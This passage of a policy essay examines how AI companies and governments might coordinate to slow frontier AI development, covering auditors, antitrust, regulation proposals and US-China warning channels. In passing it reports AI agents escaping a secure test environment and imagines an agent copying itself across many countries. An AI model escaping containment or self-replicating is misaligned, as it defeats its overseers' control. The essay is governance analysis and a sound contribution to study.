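- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

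These are more specific than most voluntary commitments, and anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to judge the auditor's work. The companies hire the auditors themselves, which may make their reports less reliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. It found that pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

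The White House could adopt the same arrangement without deciding what counts as a safe model. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

### Why companies can't just agree to slow down

OpenAI acted on the Hugging Face break-in before any government did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause was fast but did not solve the problem. In September, OpenAI's agents again escaped from a secure test environment, and the company paused training a second time, Fortune reported.

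A company that pauses alone may also lose business to rivals that don't. Invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose that each of two companies can pause or continue, and that the value of the result to a company, in billions of dollars, is:

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 | 0 |
| It continues | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains more by continuing. Both companies therefore continue and get $1 billion each, although they would have got $3 billion each if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A state can change the outcome by fining a company more than $2 billion for continuing, because pausing then pays better whatever the rival does. A smaller fine, such as the $600 million that the EU could impose on a company with $20 billion in revenue, might not be enough.

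Fear of a disaster could change the figures too. If the managers decide that the danger reduces the value of continuing alone to only $2 billion, they will want to pause as long as their rival does. They then need proof that the rival has paused, which a trusted inspector could supply without any power to punish. So whether AI companies need a government or only a trusted inspector depends partly on how much their leaders fear a disaster.

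On July 28, more than a thousand AI lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures at its launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the time thezvi discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract signatures but leaves governments to work out what the tools should be.

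On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to compete less, which would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs cite the employees' letter as evidence that the coordination started earlier.

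The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their position therefore lets a company slow down alone, which hurts it the most and helps the least, and ask the state for any further measures.

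The suit's obvious weakness is that four executives can praise the same idea in public without having made an agreement. If they had made one, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them.

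In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer pause certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause similar work until the precautions are good enough. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or a law. The paper names antitrust as one of the main obstacles. A law requiring the pauses would largely remove that obstacle, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring.

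### Asking to be regulated

Amodei proposed such a law on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- They must test the models and submit to audits.
- They must accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit must prevent AI from fully taking over the job of improving itself. One version is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next.
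- Government must be able to pace the frontier as a whole, including by blocking risky training.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He defends voluntary action, which he thinks can start a "race to the top". He writes that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is a plausible way for good practices to spread, but the evidence is an executive's account of his own company's influence. It also seems more likely to work for practices that demand little of a company than for a six-month delay, which no company would accept to please recruits. Amodei also asks for a law, which suggests that he doesn't expect setting an example to be enough.

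*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was trying to steer regulation to its own advantage. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had made a similar charge in September, saying that two leading companies were spreading panic to get rules that they could follow and their competitors couldn't.

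The charge has some merit, because the same expense weighs more heavily on a small company. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Legislators can avoid much of this burden by exempting small companies, as New York does with its $500 million revenue threshold. A speed limit on the most capable models would also fall mainly on the leading companies, including Anthropic, although it could make it harder for others to overtake them. A proposal can serve a company's interests and still reduce a danger, so legislators have to judge each rule by its likely effects.

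### What holds states back

Power over companies doesn't help a government that lacks the knowledge or the will to use it. The US government finished its framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for hacking ability might help hackers. But a developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials held back a model because of a real danger. Conner also warns, in the Center for American Progress article, that a president could use such a system to favor friendly companies. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts when it issued the June order, so suspicion of favoritism was predictable even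 if the order was sound.

Expertise is another constraint. Yang reports that the FTC is hiring technical staff for its AI inquiry after dismissing some of the technologists who joined under its previous chair. The inquiry's fifty pages of questions are useful only if the agency has staff who can recognize evasive answers.

Elections affect what a government will attempt. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States but could revive when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Voters showed in the midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI, which gives the new majority a reason to act. But the same voters worry about jobs and cyberattacks as well as extinction, and House members face them again in two years. Legislators may gain more from addressing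 harms that voters can already see, just as they may gain more from flood relief than from levees. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

Even a determined government has limited power to act on a warning. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and depends on developers' cooperation, which Chinese companies have little reason to give. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can recall them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points. A law that stops one country's companies may therefore delay a danger without preventing it, much as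 a pause by one company does.

Rivalry between states makes this worse. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The United States and China are then in the same position as the two companies in the table, except that no higher government can fine them. Fear of competitors can give a company reason to ask for regulation, but a state that fears a military rival usually has reason to avoid it.

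### Whether rivals can share a warning

Later that month, the US government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Amodei praised the channel, which he called a hotline. It is a good test of whether rivals can share warnings because, unlike a pause, it doesn't require either country to give up any capability.

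Governments will find some warnings easier to share than others. If an AI agent escaped and began copying itself onto computers in many countries, the American and Chinese governments would both want it gone, and neither would gain much by keeping quiet. But if a Chinese laboratory found that a new model could break into power stations, telling Washington would reveal what the model could do and perhaps which weaknesses it used. China's government would also have to admit a failure to its main rival, without the kind of protection pilots get when they report mistakes to NASA.

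States can also refuse to answer each other on channels they have already set up. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defense secretary to his Chinese counterpart. The military hotlines between the two countries did not help, because the same dispute made a conversation urgent and China unwilling to have one.

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that this did not appear in any written statement after the talks. So far, there is public evidence that the two governments are willing to talk. Stronger evidence would be a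 report of a real incident that led the other country to check its own systems, or even a joint exercise that showed who would answer a warning. Some of these reports and exercises might stay secret, which would make the channel easier to use but harder to judge.

### Rules that companies and nonprofits write

Companies and nonprofits, as well as states, make rules that people follow. In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Green studied how they came to make rules about the environment. Sometimes states delegate a task to them. Under a UN climate program, for example, governments had private firms check whether projects had cut emissions. In other cases, private groups write a standard without being asked and persuade others to adopt it. A nonprofit and a business association did this with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which became the usual way for companies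 to count their emissions. Green argues that states tend to delegate when they agree with one another and already have a strong international body, while private groups tend to write their own rules when states disagree.

AI fits the second situation. Developers started publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to, and METR's time horizon became a common measure of progress although nobody has to use it. States can later turn these private rules into law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a requirement that would have been much harder to legislate if no company had ever written one. The Accord is moving toward delegation, since it gives outside auditors a job that the White House defined, but the companies still choose the auditors.

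Private rules without penalties have a less encouraging record. The American chemical industry adopted a safety program called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the program with other chemical companies and found that the members' environmental performance had improved more slowly. They suggest that companies could join for the reputation and do little, because the program had no penalties. The Accord's outside auditors may make this harder, but the Accord has the same weakness if nothing happens to a company that fails an audit.

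### Who acts first, and who can make it last

In 2026, companies paused for days or weeks, and the people who run them asked for a law. This supports the claim that a company that pays for prevention alone will fall behind. Some people argue from this, and from the fact that prevention benefits everyone, that only states can deal with distant dangers. But states have not shown that they notice these dangers better than companies do. The June order concerned a jailbreak, which is a present weakness, and the White House demanded incident reports only after Anthropic disclosed its own.

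States are slow to act on a warning when they need a new law, but they can act very quickly under an old one, even if it fits badly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. That is a fair description of Congress, but the Commerce Department acted in a single evening, which weakens the argument that the people closest to the technology act sooner. The risk that a state will use a badly fitting law in an emergency is a reason to pass one with clear tests and a right of appeal beforehand. Anthropic objected to the June order, but it also wants the government to have a statutory power to block unsafe releases.

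Companies that work closely with the technology can act on a warning sooner than a state, but they also have a stake in the technology and can just as easily dismiss the warning early. The experts in the Delphi study assigned high responsibility to both developers and governance bodies, which makes sense if developers are best placed to find a danger and governments are best placed to make everyone respond to it.

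In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Although no accident had happened and no law required them to stop, scientists largely complied. They met in California the following February to agree on precautions, then resumed most of the work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. The researchers had acted two years before the government, but the grant condition made the rules enforceable. Private companies that took no grants did not have to follow them. The biologists were competing mostly for scientific credit, and a delay of several months hurt them far less than it would hurt an AI company today.
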